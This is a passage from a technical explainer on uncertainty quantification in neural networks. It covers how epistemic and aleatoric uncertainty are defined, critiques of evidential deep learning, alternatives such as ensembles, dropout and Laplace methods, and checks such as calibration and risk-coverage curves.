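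Suppose a person must guess yes or no and loses $1 for a wrong guess. A learner has two equally plausible models, and enough further data would reveal which is right.

| Probabilities of "yes" | Expected loss now | Expected loss once the right model is known | Reducible part | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | $0.50 | $0 | $0.50 | 1 |
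| 0.1 and 0.9 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0 | 0.09 |

In the last row, the models disagree, so the entropy formula gives some epistemic uncertainty. The new measure gives none, because "yes" is the better guess under both models and finding out which is right would not save any money. The same disagreement would matter if the person had to state a probability and were penalized according to its accuracy. With a logarithmic penalty, the new measure equals entropy, and with a squared-error penalty, it equals variance.

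Bickford Smith and colleagues also explain that the two terms in the entropy formula are estimates, based on the learner's current beliefs, of how much doubt unlimited data would leave and how much it would remove. With little data, those estimates can be badly wrong. The mutual information is still useful for choosing which example to label next. In their experiments, it worked better for this than total entropy, even though it tended to be the worse estimate of how much doubt unlimited data would remove.

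The decision-based measure requires more from the builder, who must specify how serious each mistake is, how the learner updates and how new data will be collected. Two users of the same aid may need different uncertainty figures because the same mistake can be more serious for one than for the other. The builder also has to estimate the reducible part of the uncertainty by simulating future data, usually with the same model whose reliability is in question.

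### Young's hidden bit

Specifying how someone will collect the data turns out to matter a great deal. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows why with a very small example:

1. Every input belongs to one of two regions, here called A and B.
2. A fair coin toss sets a hidden bit to 0 or 1, and the bit then stays fixed.
3. In region A, every label is a fresh fair coin toss that has nothing to do with the hidden bit.
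4. In region B, every label equals the hidden bit.
5. All the training examples come from region A, and the learner has to predict a label in region B.

The learner can't exceed 50% accuracy, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. None of it is aleatoric, because anyone who knew the hidden bit would know the answer. The plausible models are "always 0" and "always 1", so the formula classifies all of the uncertainty as epistemic.

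Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that disappears with enough training data. A million more examples from region A would contain no information about the hidden bit, so the learner would still be at 50%. By this definition, none of the uncertainty is epistemic, although the formula counts all of it as epistemic. Calling it aleatoric would mean that it is irreducible, yet a single example from region B would reveal the bit. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both the formula and the definition.

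Noise does not change the result much. If labels in region B match the hidden bit only 90% of the time, the epistemic part is 0.53 bits, as in the row for 0.1 and 0.9. Examples from region A never reduce it. On average, one example from region B reduces it to 0.21 bits, and three reduce it to 0.06.

Real training data would often include a few cases from region B, so the problem is less absolute, but it may be just as serious. If one example in 1,000 comes from region B and there is no noise, there is a 90% chance that 100 examples will include none from region B and so give the learner no information about the bit. With 1,000 examples, the chance is still 37%. Collecting more of the same data helps in principle, but it is a slow and expensive way to learn about region B.

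More of the same kind of data can even raise the measured epistemic uncertainty. In another of Young's set-ups, a learner predicts a smooth curve just outside the range of its data, with two candidate models that differ in how much the curve varies. Going from 2 to 32 training points raised the mutual information by about a quarter. The extra points made each candidate's prediction sharper but didn't help show which candidate was right, so the disagreement between them became clearer.

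Young therefore divides uncertainty into three:

- **Aleatoric uncertainty** remains even for someone who knows the hidden facts.
- **Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty** shrinks with more data from the same source.
- **Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty** shrinks only with data from a different source.

The health scenario from 2018 is a good example of the third kind. A few local cases could show much more about how the disease spreads in the cold than thousands more records from the tropics.

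Defenders of the standard account can say that "reducible" was meant to cover doubt that some kind of data could reduce, not necessarily more of the same kind. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, but replies that it abandons the definition as written, because whether doubt is reducible then depends on which data someone can get. Young adds that practice often follows the literal definition anyway. Developers test an uncertainty estimate by checking that it shrinks as the data set grows, and at least one popular method has this shrinkage built into its formula.

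The defence is sound as a point about meaning, and Young's criticism does not apply to every system. A learner that can obtain a label for the exact input with high uncertainty would get one in region B and solve the problem immediately. The criticism applies to teams that respond to a high epistemic figure by ordering another batch from the usual supplier. They cannot tell from a single figure whether that batch will help. They may not even get a high figure, because disagreement among separately trained networks, a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty, can fall almost to zero in Young's example.

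### Doubt about the categories

Young's learner has the right two answers on its list, but a model may lack the variable or the category that matters. The zip-code reader has no class for a splattered bug, and the designers of Uber's test vehicle had not included crossing mid-block among a pedestrian's possible goals.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) uses "ontological uncertainty" to mean doubt about whether the variables, categories and type of model are adequate. (Fauriat discloses that a language model generated the article's prose.) The entropy formula cannot measure this uncertainty, because it averages over models that all share the same list of outcomes. Fauriat argues that whatever lies outside the model is missing from the results and does not widen the error bars. Fauriat's example is financial risk models from before 2008, which left out the scenario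 of mortgage pools failing together across regions instead of assigning it a wide range of probabilities.

Fauriat also retells the philosophers' story of a turkey that is fed every morning until it is killed for the holiday. Under the coin formulas, after 1,000 mornings the turkey's belief in being fed is 0.998, and its uncertainty mass is 0.002. Its confidence is highest on the last morning. The arithmetic is correct, but the turkey has no category for being killed.

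*Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) likewise argues that safety-critical systems need to account for a third source, uncertainty about the domain. Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider putting probabilities on entire families of models, but judge it impractical. They also describe how the possible outcomes can change during use, as classes disappear and new ones appear.

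Fauriat is right that calculations inside the model can't reveal this doubt, but there are often signs of it elsewhere. The Tempe vehicle kept changing its label for the same object, which suggested that none of the labels fitted well. Another sign is a run of errors to which the model had assigned almost no probability. No method can supply a probability for something nobody has thought of, but once someone identifies the missing category and adds it, the doubt becomes ordinary epistemic uncertainty that data can reduce.

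### What a builder can keep

The two sides of the dispute are closer in practice than their titles suggest. Kirchhof and colleagues, among the sharpest critics, agree that the terms convey a rough idea quickly and remain useful for choosing training examples, as long as writers define them. Alamri and colleagues report that Sale, Kotelevskii and colleagues, who defended the distinction in 2026, hold that what counts as reducible depends on what can be changed in a given set-up. Alamri and colleagues themselves say that one must always ask which resource would reduce the uncertainty: more data, a larger model or more computing time.

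A builder can still ask that question without settling the definitions, but no formula can be expected to split the uncertainty into two reliable numbers. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests in which the "aleatoric" and "epistemic" estimates ranked cases almost identically, with correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. A system that sends cases to different people depending on which number is higher may be acting on a difference that carries little information. Kirchhof and colleagues suggest starting from the task instead. For example, if the task is to decide when the system should decline to answer, one check can flag inputs far from the training data and another can flag close calls between classes. Either check can stop the answer without anyone having to classify the uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic.

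The surest way to find out what would reduce the doubt is to try it on a small scale. A builder can retrain with more data, a larger model or an extra measurement, or collect a handful of cases from the new setting, and see what changes. The results need careful reading:

- If the epistemic figure clearly falls as data from the same source are added, that source helps. If it stays flat, Young warns, the source may be useless or may just be slow.
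- A fall in uncertainty is not always an improvement. Alamri and colleagues show that an overconfident model can become more uncertain with more data while getting closer to the truth, so the builder has to check accuracy on new cases as well.

Haußmann and colleagues add another source of uncertainty, the random choices made during training. Because of these choices, training the same network twice on the same data can give different predictions. Better optimisation, or averaging several training runs, reduces this uncertainty without new data.

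The table matches each kind of doubt to a useful response, using an invented version of the polar outbreak.

| Kind of doubt | In the outbreak | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric: chance, given the model and measurements in use | Even with a known infection rate, nobody can predict exactly how many people will fall ill this week | Hedge: keep spare beds |
| Epistemic, reducible with the same kind of data | The tropical infection rate comes from only four outbreaks | Collect more of the same data: add records from other tropical outbreaks |
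| Epistemic, reducible only with different data | Nobody knows whether the disease spreads at the same rate in the cold | Collect different data: test and trace the first local cases |
| Doubt about the model's variables or categories | The model allows only for spread by mosquitoes, and the town has none | Question the model: ask outside experts what other routes are possible, and add them |

Several rows can apply at once, and some responses take longer than others. Officials can set aside beds today, while the first useful local data may take weeks to arrive.

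## Training a classifier to report how much it knows

All the responses in that table depend on a model that reports more uncertainty when it has little support for its predictions. Evidential deep learning, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a neural network to estimate how much support it has for each class. Kaplan and colleagues proposed this method for the lower layer of their decision aid.

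### From scores to evidence

An evidential network differs from an ordinary classifier only in its last layer and its training. The last layer replaces the softmax with a function such as ReLU, which turns negative outputs into zero. Each resulting number is the amount of evidence for one class. Adding 1 to each number gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and the coin formulas then give the beliefs and the uncertainty mass.

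In the earlier ten-class example, the network has 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the rest, so the Dirichlet parameters are 41 for that class and 1 for each of the other nine. The projected probability is 41/50 = 0.82 for the favoured class and 0.02 for each of the others.

The hard part is training, because a label gives an image's class but not how much evidence the image deserves. Sensoy and colleagues use a loss (the quantity that training tries to minimise) based on squared error. They compare the label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, with the class probabilities, and average the squared difference over the whole Dirichlet distribution. For each class, this comes to:

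expected squared error = (y − P)² + P(1 − P)/(S + 1)

Here y is the label, P is the projected probability and S is the strength. The first term is the error of the prediction, and the second is the variance from the coin table. Sensoy and colleagues prove that the error term falls when the network adds evidence for the correct class or removes evidence from the strongest wrong class. They also tried two losses based on logarithms, but these produced beliefs that were too high and results that were less stable.

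This loss still leaves some misleading evidence. A network may learn to treat a large circle as evidence for a zero, even though a few sixes also contain one. If such sixes are rare, weakening the link between circles and zeros could raise the loss on zeros more than it lowers the loss on sixes. Sensoy and colleagues therefore add a penalty that sets aside the evidence for the correct class and measures how far the remaining distribution is from uniform, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty is zero only if no evidence for wrong classes remains.

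The table applies the formulas to three possible opinions about one image.

| Opinion | Error term | Variance term | Penalty at full weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units for the correct class | 0.036 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.04 |
| No evidence for any class | 0.900 | 0.082 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 40 units for a wrong class | 1.636 | 0.006 | 13.4 | 15.1 |

Producing no evidence gives a much lower loss than being confidently wrong, so the network should learn to produce none for images it can't classify. But a heavy penalty early in training could make it stop producing evidence for images it would later have learned to classify. The penalty's weight therefore rises gradually from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data.

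### The 2018 tests

Sensoy and colleagues tested the method on LeNet, a small image network. Its accuracy was 99.3% on handwritten digits, against 99.4% for an ordinary softmax network, and 83% on photographs of five kinds of object, against 76% for the ordinary network.

They then rotated an image of the digit 1. The ordinary network classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with high probability each time. The evidential network's uncertainty began to rise sharply at about 50 degrees.

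Two further tests used images from classes outside the training data. Networks trained on digits were given letters, and networks trained on five classes of photograph (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks) were given five others, including cats and airplanes. No answer could be correct, so the ideal output was maximum entropy, meaning equal probabilities for all classes. The evidential network came closer to this than every other method tested, including an ensemble and several Bayesian networks.

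The last test used adversarial examples, which are images with small changes calculated to cause mistakes. A network using dropout (explained below) stayed the most accurate on the altered digits, but it was confident even when wrong. The evidential network was less accurate but assigned very high uncertainty to its errors.

These were strong results for 2018. To compare the methods fairly, Sensoy and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the projected probabilities, which every method can supply. The tests therefore showed that the evidential network's probabilities became flatter on strange images, but not that 40 units of evidence were comparable to 40 observations.

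### Why the loss discourages honest doubt

A good loss for ordinary forecasts rewards honesty. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% minimizes the expected squared error by stating 70%. In papers from 2022 and 2023, Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman examined whether losses could also reward honest reporting of second-order distributions. They concluded that existing losses do not, according to *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), which all three co-wrote with Jürgens and Meinert.

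Training a classifier to report how much it knows is hard because training data contain outcomes, not probabilities. A coin known to be fair and a coin whose bias could be anything each have a 50% chance of landing heads on the first toss, so a score based on that toss can't reward someone for being less sure about the second coin's probability.

The squared-error loss even penalises spread. For the coin with 6 heads in 10 tosses, the honest opinion has a variance of 0.0187 for heads and the same for tails, which adds 0.037 to the expected loss on the next toss. Someone who falsely claimed to know that the probability was exactly 0.583 would avoid that increase. Jürgens and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of such losses without an added penalty, a distribution with no spread achieves the lowest loss.

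To judge how much spread would be right, they define a reference distribution: the predictions an ordinary network would make for a given input if it were trained many times, each time on a fresh data set of the same size. Most real data sets can't be redrawn this way, so they simulated a problem with one input and two classes, and drew 100 training sets at each of three sizes, from 100 to 1,000 examples.

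Without a penalty, the evidential network's distribution was far too narrow, and its parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. Adding a penalty closely related to the 2018 one widened the distribution, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.5 did not fix the mismatch.

Jürgens and colleagues explain that the penalty creates an "uncertainty budget". Its weight fixes the total uncertainty across the training examples, and training only determines how that total is divided among them. This is a problem however ignorance is defined, because the builder sets the budget without knowing how much uncertainty the data justify. Jürgens and colleagues don't treat their own reference as the only correct measure of ignorance.

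### A target that ignores the amount of data

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what several popular evidential losses teach a network. The mechanism has four steps:

1. For each training example, the loss pulls the Dirichlet parameters towards 1 for every class, plus a fixed amount of extra evidence for the labelled class. Call that amount ν.
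2. Similar inputs can have different labels. If 90% belong to class A and 10% to class B, the pulls average out at 1 + 0.9ν for A and 1 + 0.1ν for B.
3. The builder sets ν indirectly, because it equals 1 divided by the penalty's weight. A weight of 0.01 makes ν 100, so the target parameters are 91 and 11.
4. The number of training examples does not appear in the target. With a thousand examples or a billion, the network is aiming for an uncertainty mass of 2/102, or about 0.02.

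If the evidence were a real count, 1,000 relevant observations would give an uncertainty of 0.002 and a million would give 0.000002. Shen and colleagues also trained networks on increasingly large data sets. Accuracy improved, but the reported epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. The "aleatoric" estimate changed when they adjusted the penalty's weight, although the noise in the data was the same.

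The 2018 loss has no such simple formula for its target. Shen and colleagues also simplify its penalty by applying it to all the evidence, whereas the original exempts evidence for the correct class. These differences do not solve the problem, because the average loss for an input depends on the proportions of its labels, not on how many examples produced them. If the label never varies, the original loss keeps falling as evidence for that label grows, so even a few examples can push the network towards reporting unlimited evidence.

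The critics have also corrected one another's work. Shen and colleagues found errors in two of the proofs in the 2022 paper, and one of its theorems no longer holds once they are corrected. They also point out that the 2023 result covers only losses that score a distribution against labels, so a builder who can construct a sensible target distribution by other means can still train a network to match it.

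Shen and colleagues argue that evidential networks do well on unfamiliar images because they are really out-of-distribution detectors. They are trained to give a large total output for familiar inputs, and unfamiliar inputs often produce a smaller one. Energy-based models, an existing family of detectors, work in almost the same way without treating their output as evidence. Consistent with this explanation, detection on a standard set of photographs always improved as the penalty's weight fell from 0.1 to 0.0001. A smaller weight sets a larger target for familiar images, which makes them easier to separate from others but doesn't make the evidence a better count.

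The total evidence is not guaranteed to be small on an input unlike the training data. The reasoning behind the earlier ReLU proof applies here too. Far enough out along a straight line, the evidence for a class either settles at a constant, often zero, or grows without limit. If it grows, the network becomes more certain as the input moves away from the training data.

### The bootstrap repair

Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to relying on a single trained network, which gives no indication of how different its answer might have been with other training data. They first train several ordinary classifiers on random subsets of the training data, an approach similar to the statistical technique called the bootstrap. They then train a final network to output a Dirichlet distribution that matches the spread of the classifiers' predictions.

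The resulting uncertainty falls as the data set grows. In tests on two collections of photographs, the method was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and identifying its own likely mistakes. Its advantage over ordinary evidential networks was clearest on the harder collection, which has 100 classes. An older method that trains one network to imitate an ensemble also did well.

The extra computation happens during training, when the builder has to train all the classifiers as well as the final network. Each prediction still takes a single pass, which may suit a vehicle or drone with little computing power on board.

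### Doubt in the wrong place

An uncertainty estimate that does not change as data accumulate might still be useful if it were higher in the right places. Kaplan and colleagues wanted uncertainty to be low at point 3 in their drawing, a point on the boundary between two classes with plenty of data nearby. The 2018 penalty works against this because, when similar inputs have mixed labels, evidence for either class is misleading about half the time.

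With two classes, evenly split labels and the penalty at full weight, the average loss is lowest when each class gets only about 0.12 units of evidence. The uncertainty mass is then 0.89, close to complete uncertainty, whereas the counting formula gave 0.02 with fifty real neighbours of each class.

Davies, Cerutti and colleagues found evidence of this confusion in trained networks (*Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, 2023). Cerutti, Kaplan and Preece, who were on the team, were also among the five people behind the 2018 definition. The team trained 90 networks on handwritten digits and compared the uncertainty for each digit with its recall, the share of that digit's images that the network recognised. The correlation was −0.9975, so the uncertainty gave almost no information beyond how often the network got each digit wrong.

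Davies and colleagues studied a network trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Its Dirichlet strength is a single number that should not indicate which class is right, yet a simple classifier using only that number identified the class 94% of the time, as accurately as the full network.

Two related methods also train on unfamiliar examples, one using a separate data set and the other generating its own, but they had much weaker correlations on the digits, −0.49 and −0.40. Such training helps only if the examples resemble the unexpected inputs the system will get in use, and Shen and colleagues found no clear overall benefit from it on photographs.

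### What the defenders reply

Researchers working on evidential methods have mostly accepted parts of the criticism and revised the method. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, drop both the variance term and the penalty. They argue that the variance term pushes the evidence for the correct class to grow without limit, and that the penalty removes useful information. For example, a badly written 3 may well deserve some evidence for 8.

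They also make the prior's weight adjustable instead of fixing it at the number of classes. With the fixed weight and 100 classes, a network that finds 100 units of evidence for one class and none for the others gives that class a projected probability of only 101/200, or about 50%.

They keep the projected probability. A softmax discards the overall size of a network's outputs, because adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The projected probability retains some of that information, and in their tests, using it in place of the softmax was enough to improve the detection of unfamiliar images.

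Their measurements on a standard set of ten-class photographs show what the penalty does to the original method:

| | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average evidence for the correct class | 283 | 1,123 |
| Average evidence for the other classes | 1.7 | 49 |
| Average evidence on unfamiliar images | 29 | 471 |
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 90.2% |
| Score for detecting unfamiliar images | 82.3 | 84.5 |

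Removing the penalty improved both accuracy and detection. But the 471 units of evidence for images of a kind the network had never seen correspond to an uncertainty mass of only about 0.02. The uncertainty scores therefore ranked cases better, but their values were less believable. A system that flags the most uncertain 5% of cases would benefit from the change, but one that flags every case with an uncertainty above 0.5 might flag almost nothing.

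Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical defence in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*. They treat the evidence as pseudo-counts, which act like observations in Bayes' rule and whose strength the network learns for each input. On this reading, the uncertainty mass measures doubt about an input's class probabilities when the network's weights are taken as given, and leaves out doubt about the weights themselves. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty does not fall to zero even with unlimited data. Their defence gives the uncertainty mass a coherent meaning, but a narrower one than Kaplan and colleagues needed.

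Others defend the method on practical grounds. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates how relevant search results are from users' clicks, accepts the theoretical objections and uses evidential learning as a heuristic. It adds a term that rewards spread, and it stops training early, before the distribution can collapse. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) studies how these networks train, treats the reliability of their uncertainty as a separate question, and stresses that they need only one pass per prediction. The single pass saves computation but does not answer the critics' objections.

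### Deep ensembles

The main alternatives all compare several plausible networks, or measure distance from the training data.

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, trained separately from different random starting weights. The system averages their predictions and uses their disagreement, usually measured by the mutual information formula from the previous section, as the epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble of five takes five times as much computation to train and run as one network.

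*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) describes ensembles as one of the strongest baselines for calibration and detecting unfamiliar inputs, citing a large evaluation by Ovadia and colleagues. *VOLTA* (2026) cites Valdenegro-Toro and Mori's 2022 comparison of four methods, in which ensembles best separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

Recent results are more mixed. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) compared five-network ensembles with evidential networks on eight chemical data sets. The ensembles were much more accurate on large data sets where similar molecules have similar properties. But on one small data set their error was 69% higher than the evidential network's, and on another, one bad set of starting weights spoiled the result.

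### Dropout and approximate Bayesian networks

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. To estimate uncertainty, the builder leaves it on after training and runs the same input through the network many times. Each pass uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the answers serves as the uncertainty estimate. This needs only one training run, but every prediction takes many passes. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) uses 20 passes for its comparisons, and *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) uses 128.

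According to *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, and researchers now generally prefer other methods. But dropout did better than an ensemble on this measure in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), which trained networks to predict the results of crash simulations for a car's bumper beam. The ensemble of ten networks was more accurate, but its ranges contained the true value less than half as often as they should have. Dropout with learned rates reached full coverage and took a tenth as much training.

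The test involved one part with two adjustable dimensions, and ranges that are too wide can also reach full coverage. Even so, the result is a good reason to check an ensemble's uncertainty on the specific problem before committing to ten networks.

Dropout is a rough way of approximating a Bayesian neural network. A full Bayesian network would hold a probability distribution over all its weights, updated by the training data, and average its predictions over that distribution. The exact calculation is infeasible for networks of any size. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* describes three kinds of approximation:

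- **Variational methods** fit a simpler distribution that is as close as possible to the true one. Dropout belongs here.
- **Sampling methods** generate sets of weights one after another, so that plausible sets turn up more often. They can be accurate but take a lot of computing.
- **Laplace approximation** starts with a trained network and fits a bell curve around its weights. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data fix that weight tightly and its curve is narrow.

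The version of the Laplace method that needs the least computation treats only the last layer as uncertain, and a builder can add it to a finished classifier without retraining. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* cites a 2021 study by Daxberger and colleagues in which this version achieved calibration competitive with deep ensembles with negligible extra computation.

The shortcut's weakness is that the earlier layers stay fixed. If they produce much the same features for an unfamiliar vehicle as for a familiar truck, the last layer has no basis for reporting more uncertainty about the unfamiliar vehicle. The method can also require a lot of computation when there are many classes. For a large collection of photographs, *Evidential Transformation Network* used a simplified version because of limited computing resources.

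### Measuring distance or density

Distance-based methods come closest to the 2018 definition, which is based on how similar a case is to the training data. They replace the last layer with one whose confidence falls as an input's features move away from those of the training examples. Chen and colleagues name two, DUQ and SNGP, which need only one pass and nearly match deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs. However, these methods require extensive changes to the training procedure and are hard to add to an existing classifier.

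Density-based methods also try to measure the amount of relevant data, the second half of the definition. They estimate how densely each class's training examples fill the region around an input, then multiply by the number of examples in that class. The product is meant to be the evidence count used in the coin formulas. Density is hard to estimate when each input has many features. Shen and colleagues found that two density-based methods, PostNet and NatPN, could perform poorly even with a moderate number of features.

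Both approaches depend on the quality of the features, a problem Kaplan and colleagues had already identified. A network trained to tell trucks from ships may discard the details that distinguish a tank from either.

### When disagreement reflects the training

Ensembles avoid the fixed evidence target, but their disagreement doesn't directly measure ignorance either. Young proves this for two opposite cases, one where disagreement vanishes and one where it can be almost any size.

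The first uses the hidden-bit example from the previous section, where the answer in region B depends on a bit that can't be inferred from region A's data. Suppose each network trains on many simulated versions of the problem, with a fresh bit each time. Half the versions have one answer and half have the other, so the best prediction for region B is 50%. Well-trained networks all learn to predict 50%, so they agree completely even though none of them can determine the bit in the case at hand.

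Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks and labels that matched the bit 90% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits throughout, but training reduced the ensembles' disagreement from 0.33 bits early on to 0.0005 by the end, while making each prediction better.

In the second situation, which is closer to an ordinary ensemble, networks with more weights than examples all train on one fixed data set. Young analyses a simple linear version, in which training adjusts the weights only in the directions that the data constrain. In every other direction, each model keeps its random starting values. The models therefore disagree about a new input to the extent that it lies in those other directions.

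The size of the disagreement also depends on the scale of the starting weights, which the builder chooses. Doubling the scale quadruples the variance. In experiments with 256 models, 60 weights and 20 examples, the variance formula matched the measured disagreement with a median error of 1.9%. The variance equals the correct Bayesian value only if the starting scale matches the range of weights that was plausible before training. Young cites work by Osband and colleagues showing how to ensure this match by drawing the starting weights from the prior and anchoring the training to them.

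The second result is the less serious problem because a builder could correct the scale. In the linear model, when every weight has the same spread of plausible values, a wrong starting scale multiplies the variance for every input by the same factor, so the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly from least to most uncertain. Correcting the scale would not fix the problem in the first result, where the disagreement is close to zero for an input about which the system has no information.

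Young notes that practical ensembles lie between the two extremes, so neither formula exactly predicts their behavior. The bootstrap fix has the same problem, because no subset of the data from region A contains information about region B. Any disagreement between the classifiers about region B would have to come from their random starts.

### Choosing a method

No method is best in every comparison. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested fourteen methods on images that many people had labelled, which let them estimate the true class probabilities. Some methods ranked at the top on one task and at the bottom on another. For example, a method that was good at spotting unfamiliar images was not necessarily good at finding inputs where a better model would make fewer errors. A builder should therefore compare methods on the task for which the uncertainty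 estimates will be used.

The upper layer of Kaplan and colleagues' design needs an opinion, but other methods can supply one, so the fact that an evidential network outputs opinions directly is a weak reason to choose it. Suppose an ensemble's probabilities for "violent" average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Setting the coin variance formula, P(1 − P)/(S + 1), equal to the ensemble's variance of 0.01 gives a strength of 20. The resulting opinion, which is only as trustworthy as the ensemble's spread, is 0.65 belief in "violent", 0.25 in "normal" and 0.1 uncertainty.

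The table sets out typical costs and the best case for each method.

| Method | Training | Each prediction | Best case for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | One network | One pass | Computing is scarce, and the system only needs to rank inputs by how unfamiliar they are |
| Bootstrap repair | Several networks, then one more | One pass | Computing is scarce in use but not in training, and the doubt should shrink as data accumulate |
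| Deep ensemble | Usually 3 to 10 networks | One pass per network | There is plenty of data, and better accuracy would justify the cost by itself |
| Dropout | One network | 20 passes or more | The budget allows only one training run, and predictions aren't urgent |
| Last-layer Laplace | None beyond the existing network | One pass, plus cheap sampling of the last layer | A finished classifier is already in use |
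| Distance-based layer | One network, with a modified procedure | One pass | Unfamiliar inputs are the main danger, and the team controls the training |

For a team that already has a classifier, the last-layer Laplace method is a sensible first trial because it needs little extra computation. An ensemble is the natural next step if the team has enough computing power. The original 2018 method is harder to recommend for a new system that will act on the size of the uncertainty, because its developers have shown that the uncertainty it reports rises with ordinary classification errors as well as with ignorance.

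## Checking and correcting the reported uncertainty

Whichever method a team chooses, it has to test the reported uncertainty on labelled cases from outside the training data. Three checks are standard: whether the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, whether errors are concentrated among the cases with the highest reported uncertainty, and how much uncertainty the system reports for unusual inputs. A system can do well on one check and badly on the others.

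### Calibration

Suppose a classifier predicts the probability of disease for each of 200 eye scans, and doctors then establish which patients have it. To check these probabilities, the usual procedure is to sort the scans into bins by predicted probability, then compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of patients in that bin who have the disease.

| Stated probability | Scans | Average stated | Patients with disease | Gap |
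|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 100 | 0.10 | 12 (0.12) | 0.02 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 40 | 0.50 | 18 (0.45) | 0.05 |
| Above 0.7 | 60 | 0.90 | 42 (0.70) | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of scans in each bin. Here it is 0.08. Only the gap in the last bin is clearly larger than chance would explain. If the true rate in that bin were 0.90, the observed share would typically differ from it by about 0.04 by chance, but it differs by 0.20.

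The error depends on how we bin the predictions. If we put all 200 scans in one bin, the average stated probability is 0.42 and the observed share is 0.36, so the error falls to 0.06 although no prediction has changed. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls this dependence on binning a major limitation of the measure, along with its sensitivity to small test sets.

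A worse problem is that the forecaster mentioned earlier, who always states the base rate, gets a calibration error of zero, because 72 of the 200 patients are ill and the forecaster says "36%" for every scan. We can detect such a forecaster with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy). Lower is better, and the score is 0.23 for the base-rate forecaster and 0.18 for the miscalibrated classifier, if each scan is given the average stated probability in its bin.

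The most common correction is temperature scaling. It divides the network's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax, and the builder picks the constant that best fits a held-out set of labelled cases. A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities towards the middle. In the example, a temperature of 2.6 would turn 0.90 into 0.70, the right figure for the top bin, but it would turn 0.10 into 0.30, when the right figure for the bottom bin is about 0.12. Any single temperature is therefore a compromise between the two bins. More flexible corrections, such as isotonic regression, fit a rising curve from stated probabilities to observed frequencies, but need more data to do it well.

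### Dropping the most doubtful cases

The second check needs no bins. The builder ranks the test cases from most to least uncertain, removes the most uncertain ones step by step, and watches the error rate on the rest. A plot of that error rate against the share of cases still answered is a risk-coverage curve. ("Coverage" here means the share of cases that the system answers. For prediction sets, below, it means something else.)

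Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and the team drops the 200 cases with the highest reported uncertainty. If those cases include 60 of the errors, the error rate on the remaining 800 falls from 10% to 5%. Dropping 200 cases at random would leave it at about 10%, and a perfect ranking would bring it to zero. The base-rate forecaster fails this check because it gives every case the same uncertainty, which leaves no basis for choosing which cases to drop.

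Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, rescaled so that 0 is the ideal order and 1 is a random one. For a team with fixed staff, one point on the curve matters more than the area. If doctors can review 10% of the scans, the relevant figure is the error rate on the other 90%.

This check complements calibration. In a two-class problem, temperature scaling leaves the cases in the same order, so it can correct the probabilities without improving the curve.

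### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

For the third check, the builder mixes ordinary test cases with out-of-distribution inputs and measures how often a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can score well and still be useless in practice if such inputs are rare, because most of its alarms will be false. For example, suppose a detector flags 90% of unfamiliar inputs and 10% of familiar ones, and one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 10,000 inputs, it correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags 999, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct.

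The choice of unfamiliar inputs matters just as much. Paplhám and colleagues tested networks that estimate a person's age from a photograph, using drawings, dolls and animals as the unfamiliar inputs. The uncertainty methods scored between 0.48 and 0.68, while a simple classifier that used the same image features but learned from examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs scored 0.98. However, a similar classifier scored 0.94 at telling which of the two image collections an ordinary human face came from, so much of what the simple classifier had learned was the style of the source.

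### Split conformal prediction

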